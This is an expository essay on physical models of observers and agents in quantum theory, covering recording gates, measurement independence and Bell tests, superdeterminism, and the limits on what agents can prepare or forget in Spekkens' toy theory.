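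The knowledge operator is a separate ingredient, since nobody has derived $K_i\phi$ from the state of the memory. Everett thought the memory was enough. He wrote that we may say a machine "is aware of A" if its memory represents A, because A will then affect its future behaviour. Witten (2026), in *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett*, objects that this only gives a *second* observer a criterion for crediting the machine with knowledge. Niels Bohr had not explained how an observer knows what her measuring device shows, and Witten argues that Everett likewise did not explain how she knows what her own memory holds. If she measures her memory, she needs another memory for the result, and so on without end, but if she knows its contents directly, her brain seems to be exempt from physics.

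Witten doesn't claim to have a solution, but he has considered leaving "knowing" undefined, as geometry leaves "point" and "line" undefined and only postulates how they behave. The knowledge operator comes close to this, since its rules specify how knowledge combines without explaining what knowledge is. So far, the physical treatment covers records and what a machine does with them, but knowledge is stipulated.

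### Recording and acting as gates

Quantum theory restricts which functions $f$ a machine can use. A CNOT gate from a system with value $s$ to a memory qubit with value $m$ leaves the memory holding $m\oplus s$. This is a copy of $s$ if the memory was blank, and otherwise it is the result of Alice's odd-number rule, which therefore needs only one gate per photon. But no unitary gate acting only on the system and the memory can replace the old content with $s$, because that would turn two different starting states into the same final state, and unitary evolution is reversible.

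A machine that overwrites its memory has to put the old content somewhere. Hausmann and colleagues model forgetting as a gate that swaps a memory qubit with a qubit of the environment, which moves information about the measured system from the agent's memory into the environment. Hartle's IGUS would need a step like this each time it discards its oldest snapshot. Otherwise, it would need a blank register for each observation, and the supply would eventually run out.

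The CNOT gate is the most precise case of a more general way of recording. Hausmann and colleagues also describe a measuring device with a pointer that can move continuously. The interaction shifts the pointer in proportion to the measured value. If the pointer's starting position is well defined and the shifts are large, different values leave it in clearly different places. If the starting position is poorly defined, the possible final positions overlap, so the pointer is only partly correlated with the value. A physical agent can therefore have a poor record of a value, not only a good one or none.

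For actions, the general form is an operation controlled by the memory. If the memory holds $k$, the operation $U_k$ acts on some other system. The full gate is

$$\sum_k |k\rangle\langle k|\otimes U_k,$$

where $|k\rangle\langle k|$ picks out the part of the state in which the memory holds $k$. Preparing a system fits this form as well. In an example from Hausmann and colleagues, an agent leaves a blank qubit in the state $|0\rangle$ if her memory holds 0, and turns it to $|+\rangle$ if her memory holds 1.

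Laux and Cavalcanti built agents from recording gates and controlled gates and ran them on an IBM quantum processor. Their Guessing Agent records the value of a qubit, writes a guess about the next result, and measures the qubit again after a known rotation. The second result matches the first with probability $\cos^2(\pi/6)=\tfrac34$, so the best guess is that the value will stay the same, and the agent copies its first record into the guess register. On the processor, the guess was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with the expected 75 per cent.

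Their Betting Agent uses the same qubit and the same rotation, but always bets that the second result will be 1. The prize is 1 unit. The rules set the minimum stake equal to the chance of winning, which is ¼ if the first record was 0 and ¾ if it was 1. The agent stakes the minimum each time, so it should break even on average. Another agent, which ignores its memory and always stakes ¾, should lose an average of ¼ per game. With winnings calculated from the recorded outcomes, the average losses on the processor were about 0.03 for the first agent and 0.27 for the second. The agents' own wallet registers were less reliable, and disagreed with the recorded outcome in about 18 per cent of the runs. The comparison shows that using the memory reduced the losses, since the two agents differ only in whether the stake depends on it.

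### A register that selects the measurement

In the earlier circuit, a coin qubit made Alice's two settings equally likely. To see what changes when they are not, let a register $R$ select the Z measurement with probability 0.7 and the X measurement with probability 0.3. The photon $S$ starts in $|0\rangle$ and her notebook $M$ is blank. With the registers in the order $R$, $S$, $M$, the starting state is

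$$\big(\sqrt{0.7}\,|0\rangle+\sqrt{0.3}\,|1\rangle\big)|0\rangle|0\rangle.$$

A Hadamard gate on the photon, controlled by $R$, and a CNOT gate from the photon to the notebook turn this into

$$\sqrt{0.7}\,|000\rangle+\sqrt{0.15}\,|100\rangle+\sqrt{0.15}\,|111\rangle.$$

Squaring the amplitudes gives the joint probability of each setting and outcome.

| Setting | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
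| Z | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| X | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives $p(0|Z)=0.7/0.7=1$ and $p(0|X)=0.15/0.3=\tfrac12$. These are the external table's values for a photon in the state $|0\rangle$. They would be the same if $R$ had selected X half the time or one time in a thousand, because the joint probability is a product,

$$p(\text{setting},\text{outcome})=p(\text{setting})\;p(\text{outcome}|\text{setting}),$$

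and changing $R$ affects only the first factor. The operational theory specifies only the second factor. The first comes from how somebody prepared $R$, by starting it in $|0\rangle$ and applying a rotation of about 66 degrees, which gives $\cos^2(33^\circ)\approx0.7$. A larger model could include whatever set the angle of the rotation.

The register doesn't have to be quantum. If Alice drew a ball from a bag of 70 white and 30 black ones and tilted the polaroid for black, all four joint probabilities would be the same. Only an outsider who measured the register, photon and notebook together in a way that could reveal the superposition could detect a difference.

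Laux and Cavalcanti use this method to choose the settings in their experiment. In each run, they put two "choice qubits" through Hadamard gates and measure each one to get a setting. They then sort the runs by setting and calculate the statistics for each group.

The method recovers the external table only under two conditions, the first of which is that every setting occurs. If $R$ always selects Z, the row for X contains only zeros, and dividing by its total is undefined. The external table still gives the probabilities for X. To get them from the circuit, a physicist has to ask what the gates would do if $R$ held a 1. This means setting $R$ by hand, an intervention that reintroduces the external treatment.

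Second, the register has to be independent of the photon. Suppose a faulty source sends $|0\rangle$ when $R$ is 0 and $|+\rangle$ when $R$ is 1. Alice's results then give $p(0|X)=1$. If she believes every photon was in the state $|0\rangle$, she will conclude that a tilted polaroid always passes vertically polarised light. Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge a gap of this kind, because their choice qubits are on the same processor as the rest of the experiment and are not certified to be independent of it.

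### What would make the output a choice?

A thermostat also fits the model. Its input is the temperature, its output turns a heater on or off, and its memory is the position of a switch. The switch goes on below 19 degrees, goes off above 21, and stays where it was in between. Between those two temperatures, the output therefore depends on the memory. By Everett's criterion, we may say that the thermostat is aware of the cold, since the cold has changed its memory and its behaviour will depend on that change.

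The equations $m'=f(m,s)$ and $a=g(m')$ are not enough to distinguish a choice from any other effect, since even a stone in the sun has an input, an internal state that depends on past inputs, and an output of heat. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how a record can control an operation.

Barzegar and colleagues try to separate agency from mere interaction by defining an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting data into categories is enough to count as modelling. A notebook is not an agent because it stores information without using it, and neither is a complex system that never interacts with anything. The definition is narrower than Carlo Rovelli's, which counts every interacting physical system as an agent. Barzegar and colleagues object that, on Rovelli's definition, "agent" adds nothing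 to "interacting system".

The thermostat, however, does seem to count as an agent, because it sorts temperatures into categories and acts on the result. Barzegar and colleagues accept much odder cases. They say that an elementary particle cannot be an agent because it has no parts, but then allow that an electron could be one if it categorised its interactions by position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive. They also make agency depend on the description, so that an atom can be an agent when regarded as a collection of particles but not as a single unit.

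They answer that agency comes in levels. They place systems with feedback between their internal models above simple sorting, followed by systems that weigh new input against stored patterns from their own history, and then systems that simulate situations they have never met. This seems a reasonable way to compare agents, but it doesn't answer the original question, since one still has to say at which level outputs become choices. Their discussion of spam filters has the same problem. A spam filter applies Bayes' theorem to the words in an email, yet they deny that it is a Bayesian agent, because it has no degrees of belief. They also say that behaviour is the only evidence of whether a system uses Bayesian reasoning, and they leave the matter to future work.

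Other definitions are stricter. Barandiaran and colleagues, whom Barzegar and colleagues discuss, require a system to distinguish itself from its environment, to be the active source of what it does, and to regulate its activity by norms in a way that helps sustain the system. Bacteria meet these conditions, but a thermostat presumably doesn't, since somebody else sets the dial and the heating doesn't help sustain the thermostat. Everett's machines don't maintain themselves either, so this definition excludes the systems that the physical treatment began with. Jason Winning defines agency as control by means of preferences, which is closer to the ordinary idea of choice but doesn't explain what a preference is in terms of $f$ and $g$. Giulio Tononi's group uses $\Phi$, which measures how far the causal constraints that a system places on itself are irreducible to those of its parts. $\Phi$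 is at least a property of the state transitions, but Barzegar and colleagues object that the group also ties agency to consciousness.

Another test is to change what the outputs do. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat's switch to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and keeps it on as the room gets colder. A person who pressed the same switch would soon notice and stop. Both fit the equations, since the person's memory includes what happened the last few times she pressed the switch, and $g$ takes this into account. The difference is that the effects of her past outputs come back as inputs and can change which output she produces in a cold room. Ried and colleagues' definition, quoted by Barzegar and colleagues, similarly requires agents to be able to adapt their responses to their own history of interactions and feedback.

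The Guessing Agent fails this test. If the experimenters doubled the angle of the rotation, the second result would match the first only a quarter of the time, and the best guess would be the opposite of the first record. The circuit would still copy the record and be wrong three times in four. It writes its guess with the same kind of gate that Laux and Cavalcanti's simplest agent uses to switch on a device. The copy counts as a good guess because the experimenters worked out in advance what the rotation would do, so it is the experimenters who are sensitive to consequences.

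A state-transition description can therefore express part of what makes an output a choice, because $f$ and $g$ specify what a machine would do with inputs it never receives. It is less clear that such a description can express what makes one result better than another for the machine. A learning thermostat would need some signal that counts as success, and an engineer could choose either warmth or cold as that signal. Adlam and colleagues require agents to compare possible actions before performing one, as well as to adapt.

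Randomness doesn't help either. Register $R$ gives Alice's setting a probability and a cause, and it lets her act differently on different occasions, which the thermostat at a fixed temperature may never do. But the circuit would still tilt the polaroid three times in ten if tilting it began to give her an electric shock.

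## What it takes for a choice to count as free

The faulty source misled Alice because her setting wasn't independent of the photon. Physicists assume this independence whenever they write the setting as a free parameter, and John Bell's 1964 theorem depends on it.

### The CHSH inequality

A source sends one photon of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who is far away. Each has a polaroid with two possible positions. Let $x$ be the position of Alice's polaroid and $y$ the position of Bob's. Let $a$ and $b$ be their outcomes again, now $+1$ for a click and $-1$ for no click, so that $ab$ is $+1$ when they agree and $-1$ when they don't. Let the *hidden variable* $\lambda$ stand for everything about the pair of photons that helps to fix the outcomes, whether or not quantum theory includes it.

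Suppose that Alice's outcome depends only on $\lambda$ and her own setting, and Bob's only on $\lambda$ and his. Then $\lambda$ works like a set of instructions, with one answer for each position of each polaroid: $A_0$, $A_1$, $B_0$ and $B_1$, all $+1$ or $-1$. For any such set,

$$A_0B_0+A_0B_1+A_1B_0-A_1B_1=A_0(B_0+B_1)+A_1(B_0-B_1)=\pm2,$$

because one of the brackets is 0 and the other is $\pm2$.

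Nobody can measure all four products on one pair of photons, since each photon meets only one setting. Experimenters instead find the average of $ab$ over all the runs with settings $x$ and $y$:

$$E_{xy}=\sum_\lambda p(\lambda|x,y)\,A_x(\lambda)B_y(\lambda).$$

*Measurement independence* is the assumption that $p(\lambda|x,y)=p(\lambda)$. If it holds, all four averages use the same mixture of instruction sets, so they combine into the average of a quantity that is never more than 2:

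$$S=E_{00}+E_{01}+E_{10}-E_{11}\le2.$$

This is the *CHSH inequality*, which Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969. If measurement independence fails, each average can be taken over a different mixture, and $S$ can be as large as 4.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value than 2. Let the photons be in the entangled state $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)$, for which $E=\cos2\theta$ when the polaroids are at an angle $\theta$ to each other. Alice uses 0 and 45 degrees, and Bob uses $22.5$ and $-22.5$ degrees. The polaroids are then 22.5 degrees apart for three of the four combinations and 67.5 degrees apart for the last, so

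$$S=4\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}=2\sqrt2\approx2.83.$$

Experiments agree with quantum theory. Either the outcomes don't follow local instructions, or the instructions are not independent of the settings.

### Free variables

Bell wrote that he had assumed the measurement settings to be "in some sense free variables". *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) collects his remarks on the phrase and traces it to mathematics, where a free variable is one that somebody supplies to a theory from outside. Bell saw that this does not settle where the outside begins. A physicist can treat the magnets in a measuring device as external, include the magnets in the quantum system and treat the knobs as external, or place the external agent in the experimenter's brain. In the last case the setting is only correlated with a free variable, and how closely depends on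 how accurately the experimenter carries out her intention.

For a choice to count as free, the derivation requires only that $\lambda$ not depend on it. Alice may choose one setting nine times in ten, and her choices may even be correlated with Bob's. Her choices may also have causes. If she takes her settings from the digits of π, they are determined in advance, but the condition still holds as long as the photons have nothing to do with those digits. Even an uncaused choice could violate the condition if it somehow altered $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ would then depend on $x$.

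Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, argues that freedom here means meeting a statistical standard, which requires the individual samples and outcomes to be representative of the observed distributions.

By Bayes' theorem, one can write measurement independence as either $p(\lambda|x,y)=p(\lambda)$ or $p(x,y|\lambda)=p(x,y)$. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) connects each form with a way of modelling the experiment. If the settings are free inputs, as in the external treatment, the first form is the natural one, and it follows from assuming that the photons don't depend on inputs that arrive later. If the settings are random variables, as in the physical treatment, the second form excludes a conspiracy between the choices and the photons. The second form needs a probability for the settings, which the external treatment doesn't supply.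 So the external treatment can express measurement independence only as a condition on the photons, while the physical treatment can also express it as a condition on the choosers.

### Interventions

Statisticians have an exact notion of setting a variable from outside. In a causal model, arrows run from each direct cause to its effect, and each variable has a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, given its direct causes. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, use a rooster to illustrate what this adds to correlation. Sunrise and crowing are correlated, but forcing the rooster to crow early won't bring an early dawn. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(x)$ for this kind of intervention, which deletes the rule for $x$ and all the arrows into it, sets $x$ to a chosen value, and leaves the other rules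 unchanged.

With the faulty source, arrows run from the register $R$ to both the polaroid and the photon. If $R$ selects the upright polaroid with probability 0.7, as before, 70 per cent of the photons are $|0\rangle$ and the rest are $|+\rangle$. If somebody cuts the arrow from $R$ to the polaroid and tilts it in every run,

$$p(\text{click}\,|\,do(\text{tilted}))=0.7\times\tfrac12+0.3\times1=0.65,$$

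whereas Alice's own results gave $p(\text{click}|\text{tilted})=1$. An experimenter who uses the external treatment takes the two to be equal. She assumes that the frequencies she observes with a setting are those she would get by imposing it.

A coin toss can determine the setting in an experiment. Laux and Cavalcanti prefer the word "intervention" to "free choice" because it has nothing to do with human free will. They allow an intervention to have physical causes, such as the internal state of the device that generates the setting, but require that none of the other variables relevant to the experiment causes it or shares a cause with it. They need this requirement for Local Agency, an assumption about experiments on observers. By this criterion, a qubit can be the source of an intervention.

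Pearl himself seems to set a limit to this. In the epilogue to *Causality* (2009), he imagines an objection from Bertrand Russell. On Pearl's account, to say that A causes B is to compare a model with the equation for A removed to one with the equation for B removed. Russell asks how there can be two models when all the equations of physics together give only one. Pearl concedes that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing then separates the manipulator from the manipulated (quoted in Quotables, 2018).

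The physical treatment still allows interventions when it puts the chooser into the model, because a model can include Alice without including everything. Consider the circuit with the register $R$, the photon $S$ and the notebook $M$, and suppose the source works properly. If the model covers only $S$ and $M$, then $R$ is outside it and the value of $R$ is an intervention on them. If the model also includes $R$, an intervention on $R$ has to come from whoever sets the angle of the rotation that prepares it. But $R$ is still an intervention on the photon, because in the larger model it controls the polaroid and shares no cause with the photon. The larger model is also more useful, since it can represent the faulty source, where $R$ fails this test.

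So the remark shows that interventions are relative to a chosen subsystem, but it doesn't refute the physical treatment. This is close to Pearl's own view. He adds that scientists normally separate one part of the universe from the rest, which they summarise as boundary conditions, and that this division lets them speak of intervening from outside.

The remark matters more when the model includes everything. The fundamental laws don't contain a separate rule for Alice's polaroid that somebody could delete. To change its angle, one has to change the state of the universe at that moment and work out the consequences with the same laws. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* point out that if an intervention is only plugging in a value and calculating what follows, one could just as easily calculate backwards, and "intervening" on the polaroid would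 change the past.

Pearl worries less about interventions that nobody can carry out. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* he takes $do$ to mean holding a variable constant, and he criticises epidemiologists who think the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because it depends on whether people lose weight by diet or exercise. His view may be right for epidemiology, where the modeller has one rule for weight and another for mortality, but it doesn't help with a universe whose only rule governs the whole state.

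The usual reason for believing in measurement independence therefore does not apply to a model of the whole universe, because nobody can randomise the initial state as an experimenter can randomise what she does to a photon. To conclude that the settings are independent of $\lambda$, we have to assume something about which initial states are likely.

### Settings from quasars and from people

Experimenters can't check $p(\lambda|x,y)=p(\lambda)$ directly, because $\lambda$ is hidden. They can instead choose the settings by a process that is hard to connect with the photons. The *freedom-of-choice loophole* is the possibility that something still connects the two.

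Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, used very old light to choose the measurement settings. On La Palma, in the Canary Islands, they sent entangled photons through the air in opposite directions to two stations, each about 500 metres from the source. A large telescope beside each station collected light from a different quasar, a very bright and distant galactic nucleus. The station used one setting if a quasar photon's wavelength was longer than about 630 nanometres and the other if it was shorter. Each setting was valid for at most a microsecond or two, so that no signal from one side could reach the other in time to affect the result.

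In the first run, which lasted 17 minutes, the light had left Alice's quasar 7.78 billion years earlier and Bob's 12.21 billion years earlier. The result was $S=2.65$, which violates the CHSH inequality by 9.3 standard deviations. A 12-minute run with a different quasar for Alice gave $S=2.63$. A local mechanism that steered the settings in the first run would have to have acted at least 7.78 billion years ago. This excludes 96 per cent of the experiment's *past light cone*, the region of spacetime from which light could have reached it since the big bang. An earlier test with light from stars in the Milky Way excluded such a mechanism only for the previous 600 years or so, which is about a hundred-thousandth of one per cent of the past light cone.

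These figures assume that nothing selectively altered or previewed the colour of the quasar photons on their way, and that the detected photons were a fair sample. The experiment also does not exclude the remaining 4 per cent, which contains the early universe. If everything was already correlated then, using old light to choose the measurement settings does not guarantee that they are independent of the particles being measured.

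Abellán and colleagues describe the BIG Bell Test, in which 13 experiments in 12 laboratories took their settings on 30 November 2016 from volunteers who typed zeros and ones in an online video game. Over the whole project, about 100,000 people made 97,347,490 choices. An algorithm in the game predicted each player's next digit, and players scored better when it was wrong. They were still fairly predictable, typing 0 about 52 per cent of the time and switching digits 64 per cent of the time, where a fair coin would switch half the time. The derivation permits such patterns as long as they are independent of $\lambda$.

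Most of the experiments strongly violated their inequalities. Some also compared human choices with machine-generated ones. In Vienna, $S$ was 2.639 with human choices and 2.643 with machine-generated ones. In Munich, the values were 2.43 and 2.41, respectively. Both differences were within experimental error, so as far as these statistics show, the photons behaved the same whether a person or a machine chose the setting.

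However, light can cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds, less time than a person takes to choose, so a volunteer's choice could in principle have influenced both stations before the measurement. The organisers sent the same digits to many experiments, so that any such influence would have had to work on photons, atoms and superconducting circuits alike. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) accepts that the project tested local instructions, assuming the stations had no access to each other's choices, but adds that most of the 13 tests needed further assumptions.

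Abellán and colleagues say that human choices close the freedom-of-choice loophole, which earlier tests could only tighten. They conclude that if human will is free, some physical events are impossible to predict. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, reply that one cannot prove freedom of choice by assuming it, which seems right. In the physical treatment, a volunteer is another machine with a memory, and her digits have causes that go back as far as anyone else's. To filter out robots, the project automatically cut off anyone who typed more than ten digits in half a second. The filter kept robots from flooding the data and protected the claim about human will, but it wasn't needed for measurement independence.

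Even so, the two projects together make any theory in which the settings depend on $\lambda$ harder to defend. In such a theory, the link between the settings and the photons has to work through brains and quasars as well as electronic random number generators, and produce nearly the same statistics each time.

### Superdeterminism

Some physicists accept this consequence and defend *superdeterminism*, the view that outcomes follow local, deterministic laws and that measurement independence is false. Gerard 't Hooft models the universe as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. If Alice had chosen another setting, the grid would have needed a different past, and 't Hooft argues that we cannot assume that this past would have produced the same photons. Hossenfelder and Palmer hope for a deterministic theory beneath quantum theory that would explain measurement as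 an ordinary physical process without action at a distance. They argue that such a theory has to give up the assumption that the photons are independent of the detector settings.

Determinism alone doesn't imply superdeterminism. If Alice is a physical system, her setting has causes, but they needn't have anything to do with $\lambda$. A theory can also violate measurement independence without being superdeterministic. According to *The burden of Fundamentality*, superdeterminism also requires that $\lambda$ determine or constrain the settings. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) mentions an approach that relaxes measurement independence but still treats settings as external, which preserves the idea that the observers choose freely.

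Hossenfelder and Palmer call free will a red herring. The Pauli exclusion principle stops an experimenter from putting two electrons into the same state, and nobody complains that this violates her free will. On their view, superdeterminism is another law about which states can exist. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) reports that most people now agree that superdeterminism poses no special problem for free will, but finds some merit in Bell's concern that it does. On a classical compatibilist view, which lets free choices have causes, Alice chose freely if she could have chosen otherwise. A superdeterministic theory may rule out the other setting for the particular photons she is measuring. This restriction is narrow, since she is still free to do plenty of other things.

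How much of a restriction does the theory need? Hall (2010), in *Local deterministic model of singlet state correlations based on relaxing measurement independence*, found that a small one is enough. His simplest model uses these four instruction sets:

| Set | $A_0$ | $A_1$ | $B_0$ | $B_1$ | Settings $(x,y)$ it never meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | (1,1) |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | (1,0) |
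| 3 | + | + | + | − | (0,1) |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | (0,0) |

To get $S=4$, Alice and Bob must agree for the first three combinations of settings and disagree for $(1,1)$. No instruction set can do this for all four combinations. Each set in the table succeeds for three of them and never occurs with the fourth. If the photons always follow one of these sets, and the three sets permitted for each combination are equally common, then $S=4$. Following them in about 41 per cent of the runs is enough to get the quantum value, if in the rest the photons follow instructions to give the same answer for every setting. Those instructions can occur with any combination of settings.

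Hall measures the dependence by comparing the mixtures of instruction sets for different combinations of settings. Reaching the quantum value requires moving only 14 per cent of the probability to turn one mixture into another. He shows that the same amount is enough for all the correlations of the *singlet*, an entangled state in which identical measurements always give opposite results. *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* (2015) puts the required correlation between $\lambda$ and the settings at less than a fifteenth of a bit. The alternatives seem to require larger departures from the usual assumptions. *Relaxed Bell inequalities and Kochen-Specker theorems* (2011) shows that giving up only determinism means giving it up completely, so that every result is almost always a 50:50 chance. A known model that keeps both determinism and measurement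 independence needs a full bit of communication between the two sides.

The 14 per cent and the 100 per cent are on different scales, so comparing them does not show that superdeterminism is the least demanding option. The dependence, though small, must also be of exactly the right kind. Pairs with instruction set 1 must never be measured with the combination $(1,1)$, whether a quasar or a schoolchild selects it.

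### Fine-tuning and conspiracy

Hall's table also illustrates Wood and Spekkens's objection to superdeterminism. Suppose the photons always follow one of the four sets exactly as printed. When $x=y=0$, they follow set 1, 2 or 3, and Bob's detector always clicks. When $x=1$ and $y=0$, they follow set 1, 3 or 4, and it clicks only two times in three. Bob could therefore learn something about Alice's setting from his own clicks, but in real experiments his results alone carry no information about it. Letting each set also occur with all its signs reversed repairs the model, but only if the printed and reversed versions of each set are exactly equally common.

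Wood and Spekkens prove that this is a general problem. They assume that every correlation has a causal explanation, and that any independence between observed variables comes from the pattern of arrows, not from a special choice of the numbers in the model. They show that under these assumptions, no causal model can violate a Bell inequality while keeping the two settings independent and each outcome independent of the distant setting. A superdeterministic model needs an arrow from a hidden variable to a setting, and carefully adjusted numbers to hide the effects. The objection doesn't involve free will. It also applies to models with faster-than-light influences and to at least the simpler models with influences from the future, so it gives no reason to prefer those to superdeterminism.

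Adjusted numbers sometimes have an explanation. Wood and Spekkens give the example of Antony Valentini's version of de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which a wave guides particles that have definite positions, and influences can travel faster than light. In this version the numbers settle into their special values over time, much as a gas settles into equilibrium. But small departures from equilibrium could in principle carry signals faster than light. A superdeterminist could look for a similar process, and might have to accept similar departures.

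Hossenfelder and Palmer answer that a fine-tuned theory can still be scientific, since the standard model of particle physics is also fine-tuned by the usual criteria. A theory would be unscientific if it put all the data into the initial conditions and so explained nothing. Whether a superdeterministic theory does this depends on the theory. Bell imagined detector settings that depend on the millionth digit of some number, and found it implausible that such a digit should be linked to anything else. Hossenfelder and Palmer think this assumes that two worlds which differ only in that digit are close together. In the right theory, the second world might be very far from the first, or impossible.

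That answers the claim that no such theory could be respectable, but it doesn't provide a theory. Hossenfelder and Palmer agree that a viable theory needs a formulation that explains something. *Aspects of Superdeterminism Made Intuitive* (2022), which is sympathetic to superdeterminism, notes that others have found some of their arguments unclear or inadequate.

The most common objection to superdeterminism compares its defenders to tobacco companies. If settings can be correlated with hidden variables, a company could say that the coin tosses in a randomised trial on mice happened to put all the cancer-prone animals in the smoking group. Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that measurement independence concerns what would have happened to the *same* particles with another setting. Even if measurement independence is false, particles measured in January may have the same statistics as other particles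 measured in February with different settings.

This reply doesn't work for Hall's model, in which photons measured at different settings do follow different mixtures of instructions. The reply requires a theory in which photons have no outcome at all for some of the settings at which they aren't measured, because the laws rule out the world in which they are measured at those settings. The derivation of the CHSH inequality then fails at an earlier step, where it assigns four outcomes to every pair. But a defender of such a theory still has to explain why researchers can safely ignore the exclusion in trials on mice. Hossenfelder and Palmer say only that intuitions from classical systems don't carry over to quantum ones.

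*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima 2025) compares superdeterminism with the view that keeps measurement independence and gives up local instructions. It uses three standards from the philosophy of science: Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, and Imre Lakatos's test of whether a research programme is making progress. Superdeterminism currently does worse on all three. That judgement applies to existing theories and could change. Bell wrote that a theory might appear in which the conspiracies superdeterminism requires inevitably occur, and that he would not refuse to listen.

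## Limits on how a physical agent can act and deliberate

Measurement independence restricts what Alice's choice can depend on, and assumes that she can make the choice. In the external treatment she always can, because every preparation the theory allows is available to her as a setting. But if Alice is part of the world the theory describes, she has to set the preparation according to her memory through a process that the theory also allows, and there may be no such process.

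### Acting in a toy world

Robert Spekkens devised a *toy theory* that imitates parts of quantum theory. Its counterpart of a qubit is a *toy bit*, which is always in one of four hidden states, numbered 1 to 4. Two yes-or-no questions can identify the state, for example whether its number is below 3 and whether its number is odd. The theory's basic rule is that an observer can have at most half of this information.

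An observer who knows only that the hidden state is 1 or 2 describes the toy bit as {1,2}, which corresponds to the quantum state $|0\rangle$. The set {3,4} corresponds to $|1\rangle$, {1,3} to $|+\rangle$ and {2,4} to $|-\rangle$. The other two pairs correspond to the circular polarisations. An observer who knows nothing about the hidden state describes the bit as {1,2,3,4}. For a single toy bit, the theory allows an observer to have either no information about the hidden state or half of it. Sets of three are therefore not allowed, because someone who knew only that the hidden state wasn't 4 would have some information but less than half.

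Recording works much as it does in quantum theory. Let $z$ be 0 if the hidden state is 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3 or 4. Let $x$ be 0 if the hidden state is odd, and 1 if it is even. The toy CNOT gate makes the record by adding the system's $z$ to the memory's $z$, but it also adds the memory's $x$ to the system's $x$. A blank memory is in {1,2}, so its $x$ is unknown, and recording scrambles the system's $x$. Suppose that Bob measures $z$ on a toy bit in {1,3} and gets 0. He can infer that the hidden state was 1 before the measurement, but it may now be 2, so he describes the toy bit as {1,2} from then on, which is the toy version of collapse.

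All other changes are also permutations of the hidden states. A permutation counts as a physical operation only if it turns every allowed state of knowledge into an allowed one. Swapping 2 and 3, for example, turns {1,2} into {1,3} and {3,4} into {2,4}, so it acts like a Hadamard gate.

Hausmann and colleagues asked what agents could do if their only memories were toy bits. Suppose Alice wants to prepare a toy bit in {1,2} or {1,3}. An external agent can pick one, but if Alice is an inhabitant of the toy world, her choice has to start from a measurement, so she needs a rule that connects her memory to the system. An obvious candidate is to start the system in {1,2} and swap its hidden states 2 and 3 whenever the memory's hidden state is 3 or 4. The system then stays in {1,2} if the memory definitely holds 0 and ends up in {1,3} if the memory definitely holds 1.

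The trouble starts when the memory is in {1,3}, so that it might hold either value. There are then four joint possibilities:

| Memory | System before | System after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The system's possible hidden states are now 1, 2 and 3, a set the theory forbids. So the conditional swap isn't a physical operation in the toy world, although it works whenever the memory has a definite value.

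This rules out only one candidate procedure, but Theorem 3.1 of Hausmann and colleagues covers all of them, including those that use extra systems and then discard them. If an agent prepares a system in a state that depends on a measurement outcome, the states for any two outcomes must be either identical or *orthogonal*, which here means they share no hidden state. {1,2} and {1,3} share the hidden state 1, so no inhabitant can choose between them.

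The proof relies on every toy operation acting linearly on variables such as $z$ and $x$. Alice's outcome can therefore affect the *value* of the known variable in the final state, but not *which* variable is known. The states {1,2} and {3,4} are both states of known $z$, with different values, but {1,3} is a state of known $x$, so Alice cannot choose between {1,2} and {1,3} based on her outcome.

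The theorem also requires each prepared state to correspond to the same number of outcomes. If Alice's memory has four possible values, she can prepare one state for two of them and another state for the other two, but she can't split them three to one. Hausmann and colleagues add that toy agents have no biased coins, since these too would be physical systems. The register that tilted Alice's polaroid three times in ten therefore has no toy counterpart. Her circuit would fail even with a fair coin, because it tilts the polaroid with a Hadamard gate controlled by her memory. The toy version of that gate is the conditional swap, so a toy Alice could only apply the Hadamard every time or never.

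### Forgetting in a toy world

Toy agents are also limited in what they can forget. In quantum theory, Alice can forget which of any two states she prepared and describe the photon by a mixture of them with any weights. A toy agent can forget whether a toy bit was in {1,2} or {3,4}, which leaves her with {1,2,3,4}. She can't forget whether it was in {1,2} or {1,3}, because that would leave her with {1,2,3}, which the toy theory doesn't allow. She also can't be two-thirds sure that the bit was in {3,4}, because forgetting in the toy theory always makes the alternatives equally likely.

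Hausmann and colleagues trace this to limits on how a memory can change. Forgetting is again a swap between a memory bit and a bit of the environment. If nobody knows anything about the environment's bit, the swap leaves the agent's memory with no information about the system she measured. To forget only partly, she would need a different interaction with the environment or a different initial state of the environment, and the theory restricts both. A toy pointer also cannot make the blurred records that a quantum pointer can, because its position is either fully known or completely unknown.

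The limits on acting and forgetting are connected. If Alice could prepare {1,2} or {1,3} depending on what her memory held, anyone who didn't know its contents would have to describe the system as {1,2,3}.

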